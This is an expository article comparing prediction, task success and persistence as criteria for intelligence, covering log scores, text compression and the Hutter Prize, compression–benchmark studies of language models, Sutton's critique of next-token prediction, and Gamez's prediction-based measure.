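# Measuring intelligence by prediction, task success or persistence at long-term goals

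## What the three criteria measure

Psychologists have tested human intelligence with modern methods since 1905, when Alfred Binet in France published a set of 30 short tasks for children. No accepted test compares a person with a crow or a computer program, partly for practical reasons and partly because researchers disagree about what such a test should measure. Some would count accurate predictions, some would count finished tasks, and others would measure the most distant goal a system can reliably reach when conditions change.

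A weather model, a chess engine and a squirrel illustrate the three criteria. The weather model uses today's pressure, temperature and wind to predict, for example, a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, but it doesn't act on the prediction. The chess engine can beat any human player but can do nothing except play chess. The squirrel buries nuts in autumn and digs them up months later, when snow covers the ground and other animals have taken some of the nuts.

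A weather model, a chess engine and a squirrel each come first on one of the three criteria. The weather model ranks highest on prediction because its forecasts can be checked, while nobody can read off what the squirrel anticipates. The chess engine ranks highest on task success if the task is chess. The squirrel is best at persisting toward long-term goals, since a chess game ends within hours and the weather model pursues no goals. The rankings could easily change with the choice of tasks. On a test of a hundred different jobs, the squirrel would easily beat the chess engine because it can also climb, forage and dodge hawks.

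Under the prediction criterion, the more accurately a system predicts what it will observe, the more intelligent it is. Gamez (2025) defends this criterion in *P*, based on the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. The paper proposes a measure that would rank humans, animals and AI systems together.

On the task criterion, a system is more intelligent if it completes more tasks or learns new ones faster. The AI researcher H. Masum described success at a broad range of tasks as an empirical definition of intelligence. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues only that task success should play a slightly larger part in an existing definition that stresses coping with too little knowledge and too few resources, because that is closer to how people speak of animals and human experts.

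Under the long-term goal criterion, a system is more intelligent if it can keep reaching more distant goals despite obstacles. Definitions by two psychologists each cover part of this criterion. J. P. Das included the distant goal when he defined intelligence as the ability to plan and structure behaviour with an end in view. Stoddard addressed obstacles by including the capacity to keep up difficult activities under strain.

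The best-known short definition of intelligence, from McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This leaves the choice of criterion open. The word "computational" excludes the strength that helps a boxer win and the inherited money that helps an investor succeed. But the definition covers both a chess engine that pursues checkmate and a squirrel that stores food for winter, since both have goals, and it treats prediction as one means among others. The AI researcher Richard Sutton repeated the definition in an interview with AIhub, where he said intelligence was simpler than the explanation he and his interviewer had just discussed.

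In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some 70 definitions, including those of Das, Stoddard, Masum and McCarthy: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and surroundings. They summarize these features by saying that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

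The collection does not show how widely researchers accept the summary, and Legg and Hutter had already built a formal theory around the same idea. Some of the definitions also fit the summary badly, such as V. A. C. Henmon's, which counts knowledge already possessed. None of them uses the word "predict", so anyone who defends the prediction criterion is proposing to revise the ordinary concept. That may still be a good idea if the revised concept is easier to measure. A later review, *Defining Intelligence*, reports that definitions are still inconsistent across psychology and computer science and concludes that this is likely to hinder both fields.

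In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compared six candidate definitions and judged prediction the most promising, but found that accurate prediction alone does not explain behaviour or benefit. The weather model, for example, predicts accurately but does not act on its predictions or benefit from them. Chen therefore added the ability to gain from predictions, which reintroduced goals.

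*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome. Two excellent forecasters with the same information will converge because there is one reality to check them against, but two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war will not, because they want different outcomes. An examiner can therefore grade a forecast without knowing what the forecaster wants, but has to know which side a general is on to grade him. The supplement also says that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a physicist who wants better predictions has to steer as well, by planning experiments and obtaining stronger magnets.

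### What any measure needs

A measure needs a scale, repeatability and validity. The scale defines what the numbers mean. Repeatability means that the same subject gets about the same score on a second try. Validity is evidence that the procedure measures what it claims to. Chen illustrates that these requirements are separate with the example of defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. The stopwatch has an excellent scale and the runner's times will be similar on repeated runs, but they have nothing to do with intelligence.

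William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient, or IQ, in 1912. It was a child's mental age, meaning the age at which children normally reach the same test result, divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists later abandoned mental age, which never suited adults. A modern IQ places a person on a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15 points. A score of 115 therefore means that the person did better than about 84 percent of the comparison group.

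An IQ score reflects a person's rank within a group. If everyone in the group became twice as good at the test, every IQ would stay the same. Lippmann (1922), writing about the first mass testing programmes in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned against treating such a test like a ruler or a pair of scales. A ruler measures soldiers and bricks in the same units, on a ratio scale, where twenty is twice ten. Gamez wants a ratio scale for intelligence, but some researchers deny that intelligence has any single scale.

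A relative score works fairly well for people, who resemble one another. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that machines need an absolute measure instead, for two reasons. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and a rank doesn't show the size of the gap. The comparison group also changes as technology advances, so a program that scores 100 this year could score 70 in two years with no change to its code.

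IQ tests are considered valid largely because of what they predict. Binet's results predicted how well children did at school, and Legg and Hutter report that modern tests do too, and that individuals' scores stay stable. For animals, it is hard to find an equivalent of school results, and human examiners tend to design problems for human senses. Rats learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through other senses, so a visual test can make a rat seem less intelligent than it is.

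Evidence that a test is valid for people does not show that it is valid for machines. McCarthy's example is digit span, the length of a list of digits that someone can repeat back. In children it correlates well with other intellectual abilities, perhaps because it reflects how much information a child can handle at once. But the task is trivial even for a very limited computer, so the correlation doesn't hold for machines.

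In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that intelligence "is what the tests test". He meant this as a deliberately narrow starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as a joke or an admission of defeat. He started from the findings that adults could not much alter their scores by trying again and that growing children kept roughly the same rank within their group.

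Boring also had to explain why some competent surgeons had scored low on the US Army's tests. He replied that intelligence is like power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and that these surgeons had merely become competent relatively late. This is defensible if speed of learning is what matters. If the criterion is reaching a distant goal, however long that takes, the surgeons do rather better than they did on the tests.

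### Agents, rewards and the shortest program

Formal measures describe every test in terms of an agent, an environment and a reward. The agent is a system that observes and acts, and the environment is the world that responds to its actions. The reward is a number the environment returns to the agent to indicate how well it is doing. Legg and Hutter illustrate these terms with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins and whoever pays out are the environment, and the reward for each round is one dollar or nothing.

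With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. Guessing zero or two earns 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 percent of rounds and one head in only 18 percent. A player who notices this and switches to guessing two raises the average from 18 cents to 81, so in this game good prediction leads to high reward.

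Task success does not always require accurate prediction. Legg and Hutter describe an enormously complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent there could fail at every prediction and still get a perfect score.

Rewards let an examiner set a goal without words, as a dog trainer does with biscuits. But an agent that earns little reward may have failed at the task or may never have found out what the task was. Gamez's earlier paper *Measuring intelligence in natural and artificial systems* argues that dependence on goals and rewards creates serious problems for universal measures, which is a large part of the reason for scoring predictions instead.

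Outside the laboratory, nobody provides a reward signal, so someone has to decide what a system's goal is, and whether something like a thermostat has one at all. Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton* record Sutton's view, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. This definition is sensible, but two observers may find different descriptions helpful, and then they will disagree about whether the system succeeded.

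A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. By itself it only makes predictions, like the weather model. Engineers can connect it to software that carries out its commands and returns the results as text, and it then works as an agent. All three criteria can therefore apply to the same program.

Measures of prediction and measures of reward both need a way to measure complexity. Many use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. For example, a string of a million zeros can be produced by the instruction "print 0 a million times", which has 23 characters, or 184 bits at eight bits each. On a machine that can interpret that instruction, the string's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most 184 bits.

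If you toss a coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the shortest program that prints the resulting string will almost certainly be about a million bits long, because it can do little better than list the tosses. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length but fewer than 2^999,981 programs that are at least 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can have such a program.

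Changing the reference machine alters the figure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. More seriously, no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers can set an upper limit by finding a short program, but in general they cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

A familiar kind of intelligence test question asks which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Both rules fit the given numbers. People choose 10 because "add two" is simpler, and Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a rule is, in bits. Legg and Hutter use it to weight environments in their formula for intelligence, and Gamez uses it to adjust for the complexity of an agent's predictions and surroundings.

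### What "persistence" can mean

Writers on intelligence use "persistence" to mean working for a long time, keeping the same goal as conditions change, or not dying out. They often shift between these meanings.

*Marathoner* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work for very long periods, begins with mathematicians who spend years on a proof, and calls persistence a critical dimension of human intelligence. It adds that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has reportedly worked for days on open mathematical problems. Hours of work are easy to record but hard to interpret. If one machine takes days to finish a proof and another takes an hour, the second has persisted less but is hardly less intelligent. Legg and Hutter point out that, given enough time, trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence.

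A process can last a long time for ordinary reasons. A script that copies a database every night, for example, may run for ten years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, traces such persistence to memory, scheduled execution and organisations that have come to depend on a process. None of these requires a desire for self-preservation.

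Persisting at a goal is a more demanding criterion. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines goal persistence as commitment to long-term objectives despite changes in the environment and competing influences. The squirrel meets this definition if it finds one cache empty and goes on to another. William James had already used the pursuit of a goal by varying means as his criterion for having a mind. People's goals may be decades away. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) gives planning for retirement as an example, though it acknowledges that people systematically prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

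*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces scales by Chiappetta and Mahari for grading how well a system keeps its goal. On one scale, a system scores 0 if it only reacts, 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to divert, 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context or a short stretch of time, and 3 if it keeps the goal through distractions or moderate disturbances. A separate scale covers commitment over time, with a 1 for two or three steps of persistence and a 3 for long-term plans that survive mild disturbance. These scores are again ranks, so a 3 does not mean that a system holds its goal three times as well as one that scores 1.

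Lineage survival is how long a line of descent lasts before extinction. It differs from persistence at long-term goals because a lineage can survive without any individual holding a goal for long. A squirrel lives a few years, but its lineage may last for millions, through luck, climate and numbers of young as well as behaviour such as storing nuts. Two definitions in the 2007 collection mention survival, but both concern an individual's life. Kevin Warwick's is "mental ability to sustain successful life", and Anne Anastasi's refers to the abilities needed to survive and advance within a culture. Legg and Hutter warn against using survival or number of offspring to validate tests of animal intelligence, because by that measure bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Anyone who measures intelligence by lineage survival has to accept that result or explain what else should count.

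## Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

Prediction is the easiest of the three criteria to quantify, and text is convenient to predict. An examiner needs only a document and a program that assigns a probability to each possible next letter or word.

### The log score

The log score grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Researchers usually reverse the sign and use base 2, so the score is in bits and lower is better. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, one who gave it 1/4 scores 2 bits and one who gave it 1/8 scores 3. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0 gets an infinite score.

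A forecaster does best under this score by stating the probabilities she believes. Suppose she thinks rain has a 70 percent chance. Her expected loss is 0.88 bits if she says 70 percent and 1 bit if she says 50 percent. If she says 90 percent, it is 1.10 bits, because she loses 3.32 bits on each dry day. If she states a probability q, her expected loss is −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7.

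Some plausible scores reward false certainty instead. Suppose she earned points equal to the probability she had given to the actual weather. An honest forecast of 70 percent would earn her 0.58 points a day on average, and a false claim of certainty would earn 0.70, so she should always claim to be certain.

### Why compression is the same task

Suppose a predictor gives the letters A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at every step and leaves the remaining 1/8 for D. A good code gives more likely letters shorter code words, such as 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The message ABC becomes 010110, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Its log score is also 6 bits, because the length of each code word equals the negative base-2 logarithm of the letter's probability. A code that ignored the probabilities and used two bits for every letter would also take 6 bits for ABC, but over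 a long text that follows the stated probabilities, the first code averages 1.75 bits a letter.

Most probabilities are not powers of 1/2, and a code word can't be 0.15 bits long. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. It assigns A the first half of that range, B the next quarter, and C and D an eighth each. For the message ABC, the first letter narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5. Dividing that range in the same proportions puts B between 0.25 and 0.375, and dividing again puts C between 0.34375 and 0.359375. The final range is 1/64 wide, which is the product of the three probabilities, and six binary digits are enough to identify it. The receiver runs the same predictor, finds that the number lies in A's half, writes down A, and divides that half again to find the next letter.

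Mahoney (2000), in *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, describes his own compression program. A neural network gives each possible next character a probability, and an encoder then gives the actual next character a code, with the shortest codes for the likeliest characters. The size of a compressed book is almost equal to the program's total log score on it. By the formula in *Information Capacity* (2025), the overhead is less than two bits for a whole text, plus a small rounding error.

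A compressor can also be turned into a predictor by giving higher probability to the continuations it would store in fewer bits. Earlier researchers did this by rule of thumb. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows formally that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a particular kind, which it calls monotone.

Compression gives another reason why honest probabilities score best. In a forum thread that Bowery (2006) started about the Hutter Prize, Ted Dunning pointed out that if a compressor uses an estimate q of a true probability p, the file is smallest only when q equals p. He added that this was not a new result.

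Researchers report prediction results in several units, and lower is better in all of them. Bits per character and bits per byte are the size of the compressed text in bits, divided by the number of characters or bytes in the original. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so a model that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

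### From Shannon's guessing game to the Hutter Prize

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured in 1951 how well people predict English. He asked them to guess each letter of a hidden passage in turn until they got it right, and he recorded the number of guesses. Someone who would make the same guesses in the same order could rebuild the passage from these numbers. Most of the numbers are 1, so they take little space to store, which makes them a compressed form of the passage. Shannon estimated that English contains about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely.

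Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, in 2006. Entrants now compress enwik9, a one-billion-byte file from Wikipedia. An entry's size is the combined size of the compressor and a self-extracting archive, which must reproduce the file exactly without outside data. The programs must run in roughly 50 hours on the organisers' test computer, with at most 10 gigabytes of memory. The rules ban graphics processors, on which researchers normally train large language models. A winner must beat the record by at least 1 percent and receives a share of 500,000 euros equal to the percentage improvement.

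As of April 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix, which improved on the previous record by 1.59 percent and won them 7,950 euros. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes. A newer entry, *cmix-obias*, has public source code but no published final size.

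The argument for the contest is that a program has to find regularities in a text before it can shorten the text. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, gives the example of a thousand digits beginning 14159. Only someone who recognises them as the decimals of π can shorten the list or guess the next digit. The page also gives a Wikipedia paragraph about HTML with twelve words missing. A program that only matches patterns might fill in "HTML" before "documents", because the phrase has already occurred. Counting the types listed in the rest of the sentence helps to fill in "two" before "types".

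The organisers count the size of the programs because otherwise an entrant could submit a one-gigabyte "decompressor" that contains enwik9 and prints it from an empty archive. They require exact reproduction, although human memory is much looser. They reply to this objection that any program that restores the text approximately can be made exact by adding a table of its errors, and that apparent mistakes in the text may be informative. Typing y for z, for instance, suggests a particular national keyboard.

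It is less clear that a smaller file still means a more intelligent program. Fraser (2026) raises this question in *The Hutter Prize*, suspecting that recent entries fit enwik9 too closely. The record-holders' description of *fx2-cmix* supports the suspicion. The program's changes include a new order for the Wikipedia articles and a transformation specific to Wikipedia's format, neither of which would help much with a novel. The prize's rules allow such tuning. Hutter replies that the largest gains will come from programs that learn rules from the data, and that these programs will compress other texts well too.

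The size rule excludes the programs that predict text best, which is a more damaging objection. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* illustrates this with a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text. It needs about 800 terabytes of text before the saving makes up for its extra size, but enwik9 is only a thousandth of a terabyte. By this measure, a model like GPT-5 is "stupider than a cat". The Hutter Prize page partly answers this objection by pointing out that an entrant can submit an untrained network that learns from the text as it goes, so its billions of learned numbers don't count towards the size. Large networks of this kind have beaten the records, but they run too slowly to qualify.

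*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes to score models on changes that people will make to Wikipedia after the entry deadline. Nobody can store these changes in a program before they are made, so the size rule becomes unnecessary. Entrants would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. This seems a better way to measure large models, though it gives up the original prize's guarantee that a program gets no credit for what its designers put in by hand.

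### The test on language models

Dozens of language models are publicly available, so researchers can compare how well they compress text with how well they perform other tasks. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 of them: 19 general-purpose models, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. Each collection held around 100 million characters, and all the text dated from June to October 2023, so the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They compared these figures with scores on 12 benchmarks, which included general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and short programming tasks.

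Models that needed fewer bits per character scored higher. The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect falling line, and a straight line fitted to the data predicted a model's score with an error of about 3.1 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was around −0.95. On individual tests, it was −0.951 for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only −0.881 for HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which the models averaged above 80 percent and so differed little.

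Huang and colleagues call this relation a universal principle, which is a stronger claim than their data support. Only the 19 general-purpose models took the tests in all three areas, so the overall correlation is based on fewer models than the headline figure. They also left out the three Qwen models, from Alibaba, when fitting the line for mathematics, because these models appeared to have seen some of the test questions in training. That was reasonable, and it shows an advantage of compression as a measure, since an examiner can replace an old text with a new one with almost no effort. But the choice of text matters, because the correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared general-knowledge scores with the compression of computer code, or mathematics scores with the compression of web pages.

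The study also uses average benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence. It shows that these models ranked in nearly the same order by prediction as by task success. It can't show that compression is intelligence or produces intelligence. Larger models with more training tend to improve at both compression and benchmark tasks, and this alone would produce a strong correlation.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the comparison with newer models for writing code. They found no clear correlation on the Python tasks that Huang and colleagues had used. They suspected that some models were losing marks for badly formatted answers and that others had practised on similar tasks, so they gave every model the same brief extra training in the answer format. They also added other programming languages, and tasks such as repairing and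 explaining code. They then found a strong correlation (−0.956) between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. This means that each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, and so adds the most points for the best models. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short piece of this curve. Their explanation is plausible, but bits per character is a less convenient measure than it first looked if the relation appears only after extra training and a change of benchmarks.

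Two papers from 2026 give mixed evidence. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve when their results were plotted against bits per byte. This is weaker evidence for the harder benchmarks, where accuracy was close to chance. There the researchers instead measured how many bits each model needed for the correct answer, which compares one kind of text prediction with another. But ordinary accuracy on five easier benchmarks also followed a single curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal log scores have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size and design, provided that they trained on the same data.

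Other experiments found that, among otherwise similar models, those that predicted text better did not always do better on tasks. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared several efficient ways of training a model. Fira gave the lowest perplexity at every model size, but CoLA did better on several kinds of task at 130 million and 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Across 90 saved versions of the models, perplexity still had a correlation of about 0.87 with task performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied a training setting that keeps a network's parameters small. The value that gave the best text prediction did not always give the best reasoning after further training.

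These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. A measure can rank models well across a range of about one billion to 72 billion parameters and still put two similar models in the wrong order. Bits per character are good evidence that a much better predictor will also do better at tasks, but poor evidence for choosing between models that predict about equally well.

Some researchers have modified this measure. *Information Capacity* divides the benefit of compression by the computing it takes, so that a larger model gets no credit merely for its size. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the idea to a model with tools and counts how many bits of hints the system still needs to reproduce an acceptable result. This brings the measure closer to practical work, but it requires someone to decide which results are acceptable, unlike the plain log score.

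### Why an average can miss the decisive digit

The log score of a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a one-bit reduction on a comma lowers the score as much as a one-bit reduction on the answer to a problem. For example, a single digit might decide whether a 200-token solution is right. A model that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits on it, while a second model that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 6.64 bits. But if the second model is slightly better at punctuation and common phrases, and its loss is 0.05 bits lower on each of the other 199 tokens, its total loss on those tokens is 9.95 bits lower. The second model therefore gets the better average, although it would almost always give the wrong answer.

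*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found a reversal of this kind in practice. The study shrank financial language models with several methods and compared their perplexity on Wikipedia text with their results on financial tasks. Perplexity ranked the methods correctly for classification tasks but not for questions with numerical answers. Models shrunk with a method called GPTQ had better perplexity than those shrunk with another, AWQ, but did worse on all the numerical tests. Models shrunk with a third method, Wanda, kept much of their ability to classify but lost most of their ability to answer numerical questions, a difference that a single average can't show.

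Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a related result for compact transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If such a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. They also showed that perplexity can favour a less accurate model over a more accurate one, depending on how confident each is. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary text, but the results from the financial models suggest it is worth checking wherever a few tokens determine most of the meaning.

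An examiner can reduce the problem by scoring only the tokens that matter, as *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* did with correct answers. But then someone has to choose those tokens, which makes the test more like an ordinary exam.

### Two rankings that go wrong

The Hutter Prize page argues that a program which compresses enwik9 better than a human should be smarter than a human, and that most people would agree to call it artificial general intelligence (a machine with broadly human abilities). Shannon's lower estimate of 0.6 bits per character would put the human level at about 75 megabytes, much smaller than the current record. The comparison is rough because a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup.

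*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared how well people and models predicted the next token in the same passages of web text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the similarly small GPT-Neo-1.3B, both in how often their first guess was right and in perplexity. If text prediction measured intelligence across all systems, these two models would count as more intelligent than the people in the experiment, which hardly anyone would accept.

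*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still plan badly. A defender of the prediction criterion could also reply that people spend their lives predicting traffic, faces and the weight of objects, and almost never put a probability on the next piece of a word. The criterion covers whatever a system will observe, and text is a small part of what a person observes. A defender who argues this way can keep the criterion in general, but must concede that text prediction is an unfair test between people and machines.

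Text prediction can also rank an assistant below the model it was made from, even when people would prefer the assistant. A developer usually trains a language model first on a huge collection of text and then on examples of helpful answers. Huang and colleagues excluded models with this second training from their study because such models no longer give suitable probabilities for arbitrary text, only for a question followed by a response. Suppose someone on a web forum asks how to fix a printer and the next post reads "same problem here". The original model might give that reply a probability of 1/8, and the assistant, which was trained to give helpful answers, might give it 1/64. The assistant would then need three more bits to encode the reply, although most people with a broken printer would rather use the assistant.

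Huang and colleagues give this as a reason for the exclusion but did not measure how much worse the predictions become. An examiner can avoid the problem by testing the model as it was before the second training. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from one family of models that the resulting score predicts the assistant's mathematical ability, but the score describes a different program from the one people use.

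### Sutton and Patel on whether predicting text is enough

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, has a more fundamental objection to text prediction. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this "doesn't change the world", because predicting tokens does not influence which ones arrive.

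Sutton is right about the first stage of training, where the text already exists and the model's guess doesn't change the next word. Whether this counts against the model depends on the criterion for intelligence. Sutton relies on McCarthy's definition, under which a system without goals has no intelligence to measure. Someone who measures intelligence by prediction can accept everything he says about goals and still grade the model's predictions. His description also fits training better than use. He told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, and so is a kind of action. When software runs the commands a model writes, those tokens can have effects such as deleting a file.

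Sutton's other criticism was that these models are not surprised by events. Patel replied that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but denied that it had a prediction in any substantial sense, because it would not adjust if something else happened. Patel then pointed to models working on mathematics problems, which sometimes write that they have taken the wrong approach and try another.

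The two men were using different tests for surprise. An unlikely token has a high loss in bits, and training uses this loss to change the model's parameters. After training the parameters stay fixed, but the model predicts each token from the text so far, so an unexpected reply can change everything it writes afterwards. Sutton's claim that nothing changes is therefore too strong. It is much easier to defend the claim that nothing lasting changes, since the adjustment disappears with the conversation unless other software stores it. Patel also had a better example available than a model that abandons a proof, which is reacting to its own writing. A model that runs a program, reads an unexpected error message and rewrites the program is reacting to the result of an action, which is closer to what Sutton asks for.

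Patel's strongest argument was that developers can train a language model further with rewards. He cited a model that had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton largely agreed about mathematics, where he said a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He said the physical world is different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience and cannot calculate them from assumptions.

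Sutton and Patel still disagreed about whether a language model is a good starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to it and lose to others whose methods make better use of growing computing power. This argument, which he also made in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", is based on the history of the field, and he told Patel that he was speculating about the cause. It gives some reason to expect other methods to overtake language models, but it doesn't show that further training with rewards must fail.

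In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton was firmer about learning and a little more generous about language models' achievements. He and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab to build systems that learn continually from their own experience. When an interviewer mentioned that assistants now store memories of their users and learn within a conversation, Sutton replied that their weights, the parameters set in training, never change. But he also called language models both a positive example of his bitter lesson, because they used enormous amounts of computing, and a negative one, because the internet is finite and will eventually hold them back. According to the interview's summary, he put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, though he offered no way to measure the rest.

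Sutton doesn't object to prediction itself. He told Patel that prediction and trial-and-error control are the basic learning processes in animals, and that knowledge consists of claims about what will follow from an action, which the learner can check against what happens. A test that met his objection would still grade forecasts, possibly with the log score, but the forecasts would be about what the system itself will see, hear or feel after it acts.

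## Scoring animals and robots by their predictions

David Gamez, a computer scientist at Middlesex University in London, has designed a measure based on forecasts of this kind. In *Measuring intelligence in natural and artificial systems* (2021), he scores a system on how well it predicts its own future states, such as its sensor readings. He intends the same formula for people, other animals and machines.

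Gamez avoided goals because he thinks rewards are a misleading measure of intelligence. If two agents each work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to do it, a reward-based measure would rank the stronger agent as more intelligent, although their plans are equally good. A program could also increase its own reward variable without doing anything in the world. Gamez points out that people find drinking beer and watching Netflix highly rewarding, but these activities have almost nothing to do with IQ.

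*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) takes nearly the opposite view. It accepts that some intelligence may be purely contemplative, but considers it inconceivable to measure the intelligence of an agent with no goal-driven behaviour. Gamez's formula is one way to attempt such a measurement.

### What counts as a prediction

Gamez imagines a person, a dog and a small robot called a Khepera in the same room. The person sees colours, the dog smells things the person can't, and the robot, which senses only distances, registers a flat map of obstacles. Grading the person on smells or the robot on colours would be unfair, so Gamez compares each system's predictions with its own later internal states and ignores whatever that system can't sense.

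A prediction is a set of probabilities. A robot might give a probability of 0.7 to a sensor reading of 35 and 0.3 to a reading of 37. It can also give probabilities for when the reading will arrive, such as 0.2 for two seconds, 0.5 for three and 0.3 for four. The definition also covers the name that a face-recognition program attaches to a photograph.

Gamez accepts that systems with richer senses will score higher. A person and a dog can both follow a ball bouncing round the room, but the robot registers the ball only now and then, so it has great difficulty predicting where the ball will go. Part of the score therefore reflects eyesight. A person who went blind would have far fewer internal states to predict and would score lower for that reason alone. Gamez's objection about the rock, that a measure shouldn't confuse a strong body with a good plan, seems to apply to good eyesight too.

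### The formula

Gamez first compares the predicted probabilities with the actual ones using the Hellinger distance, H = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²), where pᵢ is the predicted probability of possible reading i and qᵢ is its actual probability. The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so the match is calculated as 1 − H.

Suppose an agent is about to turn towards a square that could be empty, hold a reward or be a wall, and the square is always a wall. An agent that knows nothing gives each possibility a probability of 1/3 and has a match of 0.35. An agent that gives the wall a probability of 0.9 has a match of 0.77, and one that is certain of the wall has a match of 1.

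Gamez then adds up the matches for every internal state, every moment the agent makes predictions about, and every distinct state of the environment. Two environment states count as distinct only if the agent can tell them apart. For an agent that can't see colour, a light that flashes red then green is the same as one that flashes green then red.

Simple surroundings are easier to predict, so the total needs a correction for complexity. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Gamez compresses the predictions with an ordinary compression program and multiplies the total by the ratio of compressed to original length. For example, an agent in an empty corridor might make 1,000 predictions with an average match of 0.9. If they compress to a tenth of their length, it scores 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90. An agent in a cluttered kitchen might average only 0.6, but if its 1,000 predictions compress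 to half their length, it scores 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300.

This correction has a weakness, because random noise is also hard to compress. If an agent wrote its probabilities to ten decimal places and filled the last few with random digits, its matches would hardly change, but its predictions would be harder to compress, so its score would rise.

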